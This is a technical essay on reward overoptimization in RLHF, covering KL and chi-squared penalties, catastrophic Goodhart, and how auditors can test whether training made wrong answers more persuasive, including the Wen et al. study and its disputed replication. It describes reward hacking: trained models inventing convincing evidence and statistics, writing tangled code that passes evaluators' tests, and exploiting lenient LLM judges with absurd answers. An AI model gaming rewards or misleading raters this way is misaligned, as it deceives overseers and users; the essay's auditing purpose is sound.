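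Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. At a given divergence, adding one raised the score from the smaller reward model but did not improve the gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the unpenalized run early would have done. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. A developer still has to choose where to stop, and the theory by Aouad and colleagues suggests a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

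The curves also imply that if a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model on fresh judgments for each, the final gain should be larger by b · d · ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The paper leaves testing these assumptions to future work.

In these experiments the gold model was right by definition, so the falling curves show only the damage from the smaller reward models' errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't capture cases where raters choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and cite the simulated robot hand as an example. With real raters in place of the gold model, the curve would show approval. Correctness could start to fall while approval is still rising, so a developer who stops at the peak of approval may already have let the policy move too far.

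Direct preference methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they show a similar pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three such methods and seven penalty strengths to train models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Models with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of their first pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fit these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fit about as well. One method, IPO, was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

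In these experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length better explained the change in its probability when a tighter limit kept the model closer to the reference policy. They suggest that a model that can change only a little relies more on simple features. If so, a strict KL limit could make a model rely on length more than on features that take more change to learn. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

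### When a few answers have enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows. Extreme rewards are then rare, but still likely enough that the policy can shift a little probability toward them without adding much KL divergence.

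To raise the average reward by at least 5, for example, a policy can give answers with rewards above t with probability 5/t. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the original policy's rewards have a heavy tail, where the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and when they have a light tail, where the chance is e^(−t).

| Reward threshold t | Share of answers above it after training | Nats with a heavy tail | Nats with a light tail |
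|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.01 | 5.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make its KL divergence arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and more extreme answers, whereas with the light tail the divergence stays near 5 nats.

We can write the reward as true quality plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy can't have much higher quality, so nearly all of its extra reward comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. If error and quality are instead independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

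The theorem for heavy tails proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing. They worry more about runs that hold the divergence fixed, as when developers keep adjusting the penalty to reach a target. In such a run, the policy can raise its reward further by making rare errors more extreme, and can free up divergence by letting quality fall.

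They also tested two public reward models for heavy tails. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the second also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that the second model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. This is reassuring about those two models, but samples of this size can miss extreme rewards.

For an auditor looking for exploits of raters, the independence of error and quality is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues think the two probably depend on each other in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even if their reward models were light-tailed. A rater's approval of a single answer is either yes or no, so it can't have a heavy tail. But if a confident tone makes raters stop checking, training can gain approval through tone while letting the content get worse, without any extreme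 rewards.

### Penalties that bear harder on rare answers

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio over the policy's answers and subtracts one, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. The chi-squared divergence therefore rises much faster when the policy favors answers that used to be rare.

| Change in an answer type's frequency | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
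|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 50% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 10% | 0.6 | 100 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 100% | 9.2 | 9,999 |

The first two changes look similar under KL but very different under chi-squared. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why this matters. A reward model may track true quality well on the reference policy's usual answers, but that says little about answers the reference policy almost never gives. Let r be the correlation between the reward and true quality on the reference policy's answers. They prove that

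gain in quality ≥ (gain in reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r,

where each gain is in standard deviations under the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the reward rises by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, quality must have risen by at least 0.38 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees no improvement.

This result could in principle cover raters' errors too, because "quality" can mean verified correctness. The auditor would measure r on the reference policy's answers to the 1,000 test questions. But the policy in the example run has moved much too far for the guarantee to be useful. A KL divergence of 10 nats implies a chi-squared divergence of at least e^10 − 1, or about 22,000. With r at 0.8, the reward would have to rise by more than 89 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any gain in correctness.

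Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the penalties in training, using a larger reward model to measure true quality. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. Nearly all of the benefit came from having some penalty, and the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation among the KL runs. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, since a penalty can prevent a collapse just by stopping the policy early. The researchers chose each penalty's strength by its true score, which a developer with real raters couldn't see.

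Comparing the two policies' answers is enough for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but small differences can add up over many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the situations that the policies reach as well as their actions. They expect this to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

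In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to direct preference methods. The standard method uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, and theirs uses the ratio plus its logarithm. If R is the range of possible rewards, training under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about e^(ηR). Under the combined penalty, the factor is at most proportional to 1 + ηR. When ηR is 10, the first limit is about 22,000 and the second is on the order of 11.

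They illustrate the benefit with an example that has four possible answers and too little data. In a version with 1,000 comparisons, one safe answer makes up half of the reference policy's output, and two rare answers, one excellent and one bad, make up 0.05 percent each. Raters have about a 14 percent chance of never seeing either rare answer, and the fitted reward may then rank the bad one highest. If it does, at η = 13.8 the policy with only a KL penalty would give the bad answer half of the time, compared with about 0.4 percent for the policy with the combined penalty.

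Huang and colleagues prove that their method can learn a policy about as good as any that the data cover well. Their proof assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the reward behind those choices is the true one, so bad answers that raters prefer count as good in the proof. Even a stricter penalty would let the policy move toward such answers when they are common, as the first row of the table shows.

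### Penalties in current training

The KL penalty is still typical in RLHF, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* notes that developers also use it to stabilize training and keep the text fluent.

The strength of the penalty varies widely. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common weight in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and treats a weight of 1 as a severe test. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on text-to-image models, gives a formula for the effect of the weight. If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct output by e^(1/τ), where τ is the weight. That factor is 2.7 at a weight of 1 and about 72 billion at 0.04.

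Such a large factor is mostly welcome when the reward comes from a reliable check of correctness. But if a developer used the same weight of 0.04 with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, the penalty would hardly restrain an exploit. Suppose one answer in 10,000 wins approval by a trick and all others fail. At a weight of 1, the optimal policy would use the trick in about 3 answers in 10,000, but at 0.04 it would use it practically every time. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by 25 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the weight by 25.

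Setting the KL penalty's weight to zero removes the reference policy from the objective, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy may then forget earlier abilities. But in the runs by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, PPO still limited how far each update could move the policy from its own recent version, which slowed its movement away from the original model. An auditor therefore can't tell from the weight alone how far a policy has moved, and needs saved copies of the original and trained models to measure the distance.

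## Where the comparison with gradient attacks fails

The KL penalty doesn't keep answers correct the way a limit on pixel changes keeps an image's true label the same. RLHF differs in five other ways from the standard attack on an image classifier, which follows the classifier's gradient. Some make raters harder to exploit than the comparison suggests, but others make a successful exploit more damaging.

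### Two different gradients

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, use a standard gradient attack. The attacker has an image x with the correct label c, and looks for a change δ that increases the loss L of the classifier f. Each step has size α:

gradient attack: δ ← Proj(δ + α · ∇_δ L(f(x + δ), c))

Proj shrinks the change whenever it exceeds the size limit.

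Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy's weights, θ, to increase the average reward of the answers that the policy writes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write this average as J(θ). For a given prompt it is Σ π_θ(y) · r(y), summed over all answers y. Only π_θ depends on the weights, and the gradient of π_θ equals π_θ times the gradient of its logarithm, so

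policy gradient: ∇_θ J = E[r(y) · ∇_θ ln π_θ(y)]

In the gradient attack, the derivative passes through the classifier f, so the attacker needs its weights. The reward in a policy gradient only multiplies the derivative of the policy, so it can come from a reward model, a compiler or a person. The fact that nobody can differentiate through raters therefore doesn't protect them.

The policy gradient is also computed from much less information. One backward pass through an image classifier gives the attacker 150,528 derivatives, one for each number in a typical image, while one scored answer usually gives the optimizer a single number for several hundred words. PPO uses a second network to estimate which parts of the answer were responsible for the score, but those estimates are imperfect, so training can also reinforce harmless habits that happen to appear in well-liked answers. So an auditor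 who finds that a phrase has become common can't conclude that raters like it without also testing answers that lack it.

### Training reinforces only what it samples

A search that isn't limited to the policy's own answers can find text that the policy would never write. For example, the KL divergence for the nonsense that Kwa and colleagues found implies that the original policy would write it with a probability of roughly e^(−1,300), so no run could sample it by chance.

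Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how much this limit matters. They trained a small language model on math problems, with other language models judging whether its answers matched the correct ones. Some judges accepted absurd answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". They studied 14 such patterns. Before this training, the model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 sampled answers, and 300 steps of training against a vulnerable judge led to no exploitation.

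The researchers then made the patterns more common by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them. For each pattern, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect in each training step:

exposure = answers per step × frequency of the pattern × share that the judge wrongly accepts

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first pattern to take hold always had the highest exposure. The judge accepted that pattern more often than any other in only six of those 12 runs, and the policy produced it more often than any other in only two. In six further runs, the researchers seeded two patterns, one more common and the other more acceptable to the judge. Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six.

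An auditor can estimate exposure for raters by multiplying a misleading feature's frequency under the reference policy by the share of such answers that raters wrongly approve. Suppose the feature appears in one answer in 10,000 and raters approve half of those answers. The 2 million answers in the example run would then include about 100 rewarded examples, if the feature didn't spread. Patterns in the experiment had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by the time they took hold, but those figures come from a small model trained without a KL penalty, so they are at best a rough guide. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first, so the auditor should repeat the estimate with saved versions of the policy.

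Yue and colleagues found a similar limit on useful abilities. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k increased. On one set of math problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, so training had mostly made good answers more frequent.

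Developers can get around this limit by supplying new material. If every sampled answer to a prompt fails, methods that compare those answers have nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little guidance from a teacher model can produce the first successes on such problems for reinforcement learning to build on. A teacher's answers could introduce a misleading habit in the same way. To check for this, the auditor can calculate how probable the trained policy's misleading answers were under the reference policy. If they were very improbable, the auditor should look for a source in demonstrations, teacher answers or intermediate versions of the policy.

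### One altered image or a policy that writes new answers

A gradient attack usually produces one altered image, and the attacker has to start again for the next. RLHF produces a policy that can apply what it has learned to prompts no rater saw. Deleting a misleading answer from the training data therefore won't necessarily remove the tendency behind it, so the auditor has to test the policy on new prompts.

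Some attackers do train a generator, and these attacks resemble RLHF more closely. Brendel and colleagues mention networks that predict adversarial images directly. In Głuch and Urbanke's theory, the attacker likewise ends up with a function that assigns a change to every possible input. The closest match is the Hacker policy that Beigi and colleagues trained with PPO to exploit a reward model. It maximized

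reward + λ · ln(A) − β · KL,

where A is the Auditor network's estimate that an answer is genuine, and the KL term keeps the Hacker close to its starting model. Without the middle term, this is the ordinary RLHF objective. A developer who wants good answers and a researcher who wants exploits can therefore run nearly the same algorithm. The difference lies mostly in which answers earn the reward.

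A policy is at a disadvantage because it needs habits that work across many prompts, whereas an attack on one image can exploit accidental details of that image. General habits, such as agreeing with the user or citing impressive sources, are the easiest to learn because every batch can reinforce them. They are also easier for an auditor to detect because they leave similar traces in many answers.

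### Why classifiers are fragile

One common explanation for adversarial images is that many tiny changes can add up. A simple classifier might multiply each of an image's 150,528 numbers by a weight of either w or −w, then add the results to get a score. If an attacker changes every number by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 · εw. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only √150,528 · εw, or about 388 · εw. The aligned change moves the score about 388 times as far as a random one that looks equally faint. Real classifiers are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this for small changes.

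Nobody has shown that human judgment of an answer works this way. An answer may have only a few hundred words, and a writer can't make "never" one percent more like "rarely". A careful reader can also see each change of wording. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that every correct answer can be made wrong by a change that raters can't detect.

Other explanations might apply better to people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* cites a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers rely on features that predict the right label without causing it. Raters may rely on a confident tone in the same way. The paper also cites a theoretical claim that any classifier, human or machine, is vulnerable to adversarial examples if its input has many dimensions and it sometimes errs on ordinary variations of that input. Even if this is true, people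 and machines may be vulnerable to different examples.

### What altered images do to people

Three studies tested people on images that researchers had altered by following the gradients of neural networks.

| Study | Viewing time | Size of the change, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* | 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a mask | Up to 32 | 29 of 35 people made more mistakes telling cats from dogs than they did with unaltered images |
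| *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* | Unlimited | 2 | 52% of choices followed the attack, against 50% by chance |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 milliseconds | Typically about 20 | About 90% of reports no longer named the original category, and 60% named the attacker's target when there was one, against about 11% by chance |

To check whether the changes just made the images harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the changes upside down before adding them to the images, which kept the amount of distortion about the same. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 made more mistakes with the original attack than with the flipped one. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane, and the attack influenced which one they chose. But the altered images generally didn't fool people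 who had unlimited time to look.

The 52 percent in the second study doesn't contradict this, because participants answered a different question. They saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed something else. The attack could influence their choice without making them mistake the picture for a cat. A neural network that the attack hadn't targeted made the choice the attack intended 85.3 percent of the time.

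Gaziv and colleagues found far larger effects when they designed the image changes using networks trained to resist small attacks. Changes of the same size designed with ordinary networks had almost no effect on people. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. But the changes that worked were large enough to add recognizable features of another animal, and the researchers counted any answer other than the original category as a disruption. Some of those answers may therefore have been reasonable descriptions of the altered image.

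This result suggests that the weaknesses of an attack-resistant reward model could carry over to raters more often, but the evidence from images is mixed. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 images on which two attack-resistant classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fit better. The four classifiers tested predicted people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority choice of other participants predicted them at least 85 percent of the time.

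The average had to be about 50 percent, because each choice had to match one of the two classifiers. The more informative results are that none of the four classifiers clearly outperformed the others, and that 17 other resistant classifiers agreed with individual participants only 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Reznik and colleagues note that each person may have their own weaknesses that remain hidden because researchers can't easily target an individual.

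Agreement between people and machines also depends on how researchers test it. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict how a machine will label an altered image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement fell nearly to chance when researchers controlled for factors such as which images they used and which labels they offered.

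The image studies are weak evidence about raters. Recognizing an animal at a glance takes a fraction of a second, whereas judging an answer may take several minutes of reading, calculating and searching for sources. The image studies can use the original picture's label as the right answer because the changes are small, but an answer written from scratch has no original with a known label. Text can also mislead in ways a photograph can't, such as through false citations and plausible arguments. So neither the small effects on careful viewers nor the large effects at 200 milliseconds show how easily raters can be fooled. An auditor still needs to test people on actual answers, and repeating the test with more time than the original raters had would show how many mistakes came from haste.

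### Approval usually goes with being right

An attacker tries to cause errors, but an RLHF developer rewards approval, and raters usually prefer correct answers when they can recognize them. Optimizing for approval can therefore find better answers as well as exploits. For instance, light optimization improved the summaries in experiments by Stiennon and colleagues.

A correlation between approval and correctness doesn't guarantee that raising approval will raise correctness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about proxy rewards, measures that stand in for a true goal. A proxy is hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. On a set of policies that can vary continuously in every direction, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all the policies equally or ranks them exactly as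 the true reward does. Approval that correlates strongly with correctness but sometimes ranks policies differently would still be hackable.

But the theorem shows only that a harmful switch exists, not that training will make it or that training from a particular reference policy will do more harm than good. A second theorem shows that with finitely many policies, some imperfect proxies are safe, apart from certain special cases. For a given run, it matters more whether the policy can produce the right answer and whether raters can recognize it.

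Suppose 10 percent of the reference policy's answers are wrong but persuasive. Another 50 percent are correct on questions within its reach, but only 0.1 percent are correct on questions beyond it. The rest are plainly wrong and earn 0. If raters can check the answers, correct ones earn 1 and persuasive errors earn 0.2. If they can't, correct answers earn 0 and persuasive errors earn 0.5. Training at η = 3 then has these effects.

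| Questions | Correct answers | Persuasive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach, and raters can check | From 50% to 95% | From 10% to 2% |
| Within reach, but raters can't check | From 50% to 37% | From 10% to 33% |
| Beyond reach, but raters can check | From 0.1% to 2% | From 10% to 17% |
| Beyond reach, and raters can't check | From 0.1% to 0.07% | From 10% to 33% |

In the first row, being right is the easiest way to win approval, so training improves the policy and removes most persuasive errors. In the last row, persuasion is almost the only way to win approval. Careful raters aren't always enough. In the third row, they give persuasive errors little reward, but the policy produces hardly any correct answers to compete with them.

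Lyu and colleagues observed this effect of difficulty with their language-model judges. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the original model solved about 17 or 76 percent of the problems. In seven pairs, exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, and it never occurred on the easy ones. Part of the reason was their training algorithm, which scores each answer relative to seven others for the same prompt. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

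√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An exploit's advantage is 2.5 when it is the only accepted answer and 0.5 when the judge accepts six of the eight answers. On hard problems, often none of the other answers are correct, so the same exploit produces a much larger update than it would on easier ones. Other algorithms may not magnify the difference in this way. The experiment also didn't involve human raters, and most people would have rejected a lone bracket as an answer.

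The auditor of the example run can sort the 1,000 test questions before looking at the trained policy. Sampling sixteen answers to each question from the reference policy shows roughly which ones it could answer correctly. New raters working under the original conditions show where people can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose 800 questions belong in the first row of the table and 200 in the last, where the reference policy couldn't answer correctly and raters couldn't check. Among those 200, persuasive errors rise from 20 to 66 after training, even though across all 1,000 they fall from 100 to 80 and accuracy rises from 40 to 76 percent.

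## Testing a trained model: approval gained against correctness gained

To find out whether training exploited its raters, the auditor of the example run has the reference policy and the trained policy each answer the 1,000 test questions once, as they would for a user. New raters judge whether each of the 2,000 answers is correct, without knowing which policy wrote it. The auditor separately compares each answer with the known correct answer.

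The new raters work under the same conditions as the original raters, as in the earlier test of high-reward answers. No rater should judge two answers to the same question, because reading the first makes it easier to judge the second. Some people approve more readily than others, so each rater should get equal numbers of answers from the two policies. With fifty new raters, each rater judges 20 answers from each policy. Suppose the results are as follows.

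| | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and raters approve | 480 | 527 |
| Correct, but raters reject | 120 | 93 |
| Wrong, but raters approve | 160 | 228 |
| Wrong, and raters reject | 240 | 152 |

Correct answers rise from 600 to 620, and approvals from 640 to 755. The gain of 20 correct answers may be due to chance. If training fixed 100 errors and introduced 80 new ones, chance alone would typically shift the net gain by about 13. The gain of 115 approvals is more than five times what chance would typically produce.

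Approval can legitimately rise more than correctness if raters reject fewer correct answers. Here they rejected 120 correct answers from the reference policy and 93 from the trained one, perhaps because the trained policy gives better explanations. The trained policy gained 47 approvals on correct answers and 68 on wrong ones. The auditor therefore needs a third figure, the false-positive rate, or the share of wrong answers that raters approve. It rises from 40 percent (160 of 400) to 60 percent (228 of 380).

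### Comparing the same questions

Even that rise in the false-positive rate could occur without any wrong answer becoming more convincing. Suppose half of the reference policy's 400 errors are easy to spot and raters approve 20 percent of them, while the other half are hard to spot and raters approve 60 percent, for a total of 160 approvals. Now suppose training fixes all 200 easy errors and introduces 180 new hard ones. The trained policy then has 380 errors, all hard to spot, and raters approve 60 percent of them, or 228. These totals match the table, but the false-positive rate has risen only because the mix of errors has changed.

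The auditor can rule this out by looking only at questions that both policies got wrong. In the case just described, there are 200 such questions, and raters approve 120 answers from each policy, so the approval rate doesn't change. Suppose instead that both policies got the same 300 questions wrong, and raters approved 126 of the reference policy's answers and 183 of the trained policy's. The approval rate has risen from 42 to 61 percent on identical questions, so the cause must be in the answers. Chance would typically shift this difference by about 4 points, or by about 10 with only 50 shared errors, so the test set needs plenty of questions that the trained policy still gets wrong.

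This comparison leaves out the 80 errors that training introduced, which the auditor should report separately. It also counts all wrong answers the same, whether a program fails one test or most of them.

### The study by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues presented a test of this kind, with human evaluators, at ICLR 2025. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Two models that both get a question wrong have therefore chosen the same option, and only their arguments differ. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

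The starting models had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them with PPO on three rewards:

- For QuALITY, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question.
- Also for QuALITY, a general reward model learned from comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.
- For APPS, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

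Wen and colleagues designed the third reward to imitate evaluators instead of training it on people's choices. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with their judgments.

Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers and editors, judged the QuALITY answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The researchers had hired more people but dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed with the model too readily. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know which model had written an answer,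 and none of them saw a question twice.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-positive rate where both models were wrong | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

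Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than tossing a coin. If about half of the answers were correct, it means evaluators approved wrong answers more often than correct ones.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each dataset. On 200 of these, the two models were either both right or both wrong, with the two groups balanced. The false-positive comparison therefore uses roughly 100 questions, so chance would typically shift it by about 7 points, well below the observed rises of 18 to 24 points. The result for programs is less reliable in another way, because it depends on ten people. The increase in their individual error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for both QuALITY rewards).

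Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models as the starting model. They used the full three minutes for both sets of QuALITY answers, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the starting model's). The starting model often argued inconsistently or invented irrelevant evidence, while the trained models kept to one line of argument and invented evidence that evaluators found convincing. In one case, a trained model made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

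The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed all the tests an evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent, but its clear structure let evaluators find the error easily.

Wen and colleagues also used PPO to train models directly on correctness, with the known answers or the full set of tests as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than PPO itself, caused most of the harm.

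### The failed replication

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had wanted to build on the study, so they first reran its code for QuALITY with the general reward and got a similar result. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models chose one letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The starting model in the published code already chose B for 88.5 percent of questions.

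Looking for the cause, they found that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories and check whether the shortened version still contained enough information to answer the question. In 86 to 88 percent of examples, it did not. GPT-4o answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly when given the full stories, so it was a reasonable judge of this.

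The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning they received the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the discussion of the results does not address the story's absence.

Most questions were therefore too hard for the policy and impossible to check, and on such questions training mainly rewards persuasion. Any developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid this.

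Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version in which they gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the policy justify its answer before choosing. This time the reward rose and accuracy rose with it, from 49 to 72 percent.

To separate the causes, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories and withheld them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so changing the model or prompts must have removed the original decline.

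The two teams also looked for different effects. Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking as a rise in reward with a fall in accuracy. Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rises more than correctness, which can be true even if accuracy doesn't fall. A run in which reward rises and accuracy stays near chance could still fit their claim if human approval of the answers also rises.

The critique covers programs in less detail, and Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain a model on this task. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input, so their endings were cut off. The policy also had to fit each program into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read.

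Their replication therefore covers one of three settings, with a different base model, and includes no human study. Their computing budget was tight, and each corrected run took about three days on eight high-end processors. For an auditor, the missing human study is the most important gap, because the corrected policy still got 28 percent of questions wrong and nobody has asked people to judge those answers. Those errors could have become more persuasive even as the policy's accuracy improved.

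### The reply, and what survives

The original authors replied that popular reinforcement-learning software often shortens inputs, and that although the largest AI companies can afford to train on long texts, many others can't. They said they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They stood by their description of the deception as unintended, but accepted that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

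The point about time is partly fair, because many raters do judge answers without reading the sources. But a rater with three minutes and the passage can at least look up a quotation, as the study's evaluators could, while a reward model that never receives the story can't. It is also unclear from the reply why a developer would keep training a policy on questions that the policy mostly can't answer.

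The critique does not invalidate the human measurements. The trained policies did persuade people to accept more wrong answers, even though those people had the passage, had a financial reason to be accurate, and had no part in the training. Nobody told the policies to deceive, and arguments that scored well with a reward model also persuaded people. But the QuALITY results can't be used to estimate how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

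The result for programs is more reliable, since most problem descriptions were complete and the reward could at least run the code. But nobody has repeated it with complete inputs, and it comes from a reward that deliberately copied evaluators' shortcuts. It is good evidence that optimizing for a few simple tests produces programs that pass other simple tests, but weaker evidence about reward models that learn from people's comparisons.

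Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They question only what the study shows about ordinary training on annotators' judgments.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's answers received the evaluator's top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. In a test on politically sensitive topics, vague "weasel words" increased by about 10 percent and unverified claims by about 4 percent. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but the figures don't include a false-positive rate, so they can't show that evaluators accepted more wrong answers.

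### Checks that would have caught the faults

Most of the faults in the QuALITY experiment were visible before any evaluator saw an answer. An auditor can look for similar ones in a few hours:

- Read a sample of exactly what the policy and the reward model receive, and try to answer the questions from it. A few dozen shortened stories would have been enough to reveal the problem.
- Make the training program stop if an input is missing. The team behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found in a pilot that their reward had run without one of its inputs, scored that part as zero and reported no error. Their program now refuses to start without the necessary data, and checks after training that the data reached the reward.
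- Test the reward model before training against it. It should prefer a correct answer to a wrong one when both come with equally fluent arguments, and a model that can't see the story will do little better than guessing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) presents an audit that detects dangerous automatic checkers at this stage.
- Count how often the policy gives each answer. The starting model's preference for B would have stood out immediately.
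- Compare accuracy with guessing. A score near 50 percent on questions with two options suggests that the policy isn't using the passage.
- Train one policy on known answers and another on random rewards. If the first doesn't improve, the policy may lack information, and if the second improves, the gain didn't come from the reward's content. Wen and colleagues ran the first control, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* includes the second.

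In the first control, correctness improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded known answers, presumably with the same shortened stories. The policy could therefore learn something about which option was right, perhaps from the wording of the options. A gain in this control doesn't prove that the inputs are complete.

### Where the reward gains fall

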